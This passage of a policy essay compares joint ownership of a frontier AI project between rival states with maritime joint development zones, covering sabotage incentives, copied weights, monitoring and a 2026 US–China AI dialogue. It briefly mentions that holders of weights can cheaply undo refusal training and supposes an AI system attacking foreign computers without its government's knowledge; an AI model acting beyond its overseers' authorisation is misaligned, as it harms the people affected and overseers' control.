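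A cheap, deniable attack seems more likely than open war. Mueller mentions cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and notes that the threat of retaliation is weak against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. A stake in the project may also be a weak deterrent. Suppose A's share earns 20 a year and secret sabotage delays the project by a year. A loses at most 20 and still owns its share. If the delay lets A's own programme catch up, the sabotage may be well worth the loss.

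A modest stake could still help if the rival is only moderately afraid. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that decisive AI is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state's independence. If the rival gives each of these events a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, it puts the overall danger at one in eight. Joint ownership that halved its estimate of the third would reduce the danger to one in 16, which might be enough to make an attack seem unwise.

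### Shared gas and shared AI

A joint AI project would resemble a joint development zone in several ways, but most of the differences weaken the argument that partners would protect the project.

| Feature | Joint development zone | Joint frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Value at signing | Uncertain until companies drill | Uncertain until developers train and test the model |
| If each side goes alone | Both may waste gas | Both may neglect safety |
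| Unequal partners | The weaker one can often block investment | The leader can continue without the other |
| Public opinion | Often hostile, especially over islands | Leaders describe a race they must win |
| Outsiders | They can protest or harass the project | They can also build a rival system |
| What the partners share | Gas stays in place until someone extracts it, and then it runs out | A partner can copy the weights and keep them |
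| Monitoring | Meters measure the gas | Use inside a data centre is hard to see |
| What a share provides | Mostly revenue | Revenue and perhaps military power |
| Private investors | Many avoid disputed seabed | They can invest without the rival's consent |

Uncertainty about the value of AI could make an agreement easier, as it sometimes does in maritime disputes, because neither side knows what it is giving up. But a side that expects to win the AI race has less reason to sign early. Patell and Guest think the United States has several advantages in AI and that a small lead might grow into a much larger one.

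A drainage race reduces the amount of gas the two sides recover, and an AI race may lead developers to neglect safety to save time. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks companies are already doing this. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race could end with people losing control of the technology altogether. That would hurt the winner too, so the reason to cooperate is stronger for AI than for gas. Even so, RAND's model of the race suggests that states will keep speeding up until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

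The threat of retaliation is also less useful in AI, because cheating might give a state a permanent lead, and its rival may then be unable to retaliate. In the drainage game, a state that values each round at 90 percent of the one before gains 10 by cheating but loses 180 in today's value to later retaliation. If a permanent lead were worth 90 a round, instead of the 50 from cooperating, the extra 40 a round would be worth 360 today. The state would then do better on average by cheating if its chance of gaining that lead were above about 31 percent.

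Countries sharing frontier AI would probably be unequal partners, as Australia and Timor-Leste were. Timor-Leste improved its share of Greater Sunrise partly because companies needed its consent to develop the field. An American AI company doesn't need China's consent to train a model. Bostrom noted in 2025 that frontier companies had so far raised enough private money, though he expected them to need hundreds of billions of dollars. A weaker country therefore can't delay investment just by disputing ownership.

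Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to a reluctant oil company. Taiwan makes a large share of them, and Bostrom notes that the United States has influence over the supply chain. But chips give bargaining power to the countries that control them, whereas an unresolved seabed claim can give it to either side.

It's unclear how the public would react to sharing AI. People may accept it more easily than sharing a disputed islet, which they learn at school is part of their homeland. But President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A leader who has promised victory will have trouble explaining why the rival should own half of the result. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country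 seemed to benefit.

The most direct problem for the shared-stake argument is that a model's weights can be copied. A state that wrecks a gas platform in a joint zone loses its own income from it, but a state with a copy of the weights can damage the joint data centre and keep using the model at home. The attack might also make its copy more valuable by slowing down its partners.

However, copying could make an attack less necessary. If both partners have the same model, neither has to fear that the other will have sole control of it. They would still be unequal if one had more computers to run it on or a military better able to use it. Even if they started out equal, one partner might use its copy to build a better model in secret.

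Shared rules on using the model would be hard to enforce once each partner had the weights. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest cite evidence that someone with the weights can cheaply undo this training. The joint authority in a gas zone can measure how much gas leaves the field and take its royalty, but an AI authority would have to know what its partners were asking the model to do inside their own military networks.

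Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspections would be difficult because the same AI can plan deliveries or coordinate drones. Inspectors would need to look closely at how a country uses it, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of shared ownership. The cartel would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones, for example by requiring different hardware.

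A joint AI project could change the military balance even if both partners used it only for civilian work. One partner might use the shared model for scientific research, then use the discoveries to build weapons. Gas revenue can also pay for weapons, but usually too slowly to alarm the other partner.

The main bargain behind a joint development zone also has no close equivalent in AI. Claimants can put off the question of title because the seabed will still be there. Rivals in AI worry about who will lead, and research goes on while they negotiate, so a without-prejudice clause would do little for a country that was falling behind.

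### Programmes outside the shared project

A government could join a shared project and still run its own programme. Bostrom accepts that countries such as China may do this even if they own a large part of an American company and trust the United States to respect their shares. They would still worry about depending on foreign technology and losing access to the best models. He hopes only that ownership would make their programmes somewhat smaller or less urgent.

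He also mentions the precedent of Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. Its member states held shares and received a return on their investment, but the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a rival system, Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellites of their own.

Joint development zones have the same problem, as the Falklands licensing round outside the Special Area showed. An outside AI programme would threaten the shared project more than an outside oil well threatens a joint zone, because staff could use what they learned in the shared project in their own country's programme. A partner that left could also keep its knowledge and perhaps the weights, whereas a state that leaves a joint development zone can't take the gas field with it.

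An outside programme also reduces what its owner would lose by attacking the shared project. Suppose the shared project is worth 100 and A owns half. Without a programme of its own, A loses 50 if it destroys the project. If A has a programme that would be worth 60 once the shared project was gone, it gains 10, minus the cost of the attack. So a partner with a strong programme at home may have a reason to sabotage the shared project. Sabotage may also be easier for a partner than for an outsider, because some of the partner's own people work there.

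A secret AI project is much harder to find than an oil rig in disputed waters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether states could agree early to avoid secret projects, and suggests tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. These measures could help, but Patell and Guest warn that ruling out hidden projects might require intrusive monitoring of computing power across a whole country.

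Bostrom suggests a way for foreign partners to protect their shares without constant inspections. A group of countries would each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. No country could stop the work alone, but two-thirds of them together might. If American allies held most of the keys, China would get little protection. A veto for every country would let any one of them halt the project, much as either co-chairman can block a decision in the Malaysia–Thailand zone. Gas stays underground during a deadlock, but an AI project that stopped for a year might fall behind programmes outside it.

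The keys also wouldn't affect computers outside the project. Joint ownership would remove the fear of a rival's lead only if the partners limited their national programmes and could check that the limits held. Such limits would probably do more to prevent an attack than the shares would. In 2025 Bostrom thought it a remote prospect that the United States and China would both close their domestic projects in favour of a joint one.

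### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

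On 10 November, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they would continue to compete. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

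This is closer to the notice and shared information that the tribunal expected from Guyana in its dispute with Suriname, and it involves no joint ownership or limits on either country's programme. Such a channel could help if an AI system attacked foreign computers without its government's knowledge, since the victim might otherwise assume that the government had ordered the attack.

Sharing test methods could also reduce one of Fearon's causes of war, disagreement about who would win. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles and that current methods of measuring it are unreliable, so two governments could both think they were ahead. Unlike a joint seabed survey, joint AI tests could reveal something about the balance of power as well as the resource. But if they showed that one side was about to pull far ahead, they could give the other a reason to attack.
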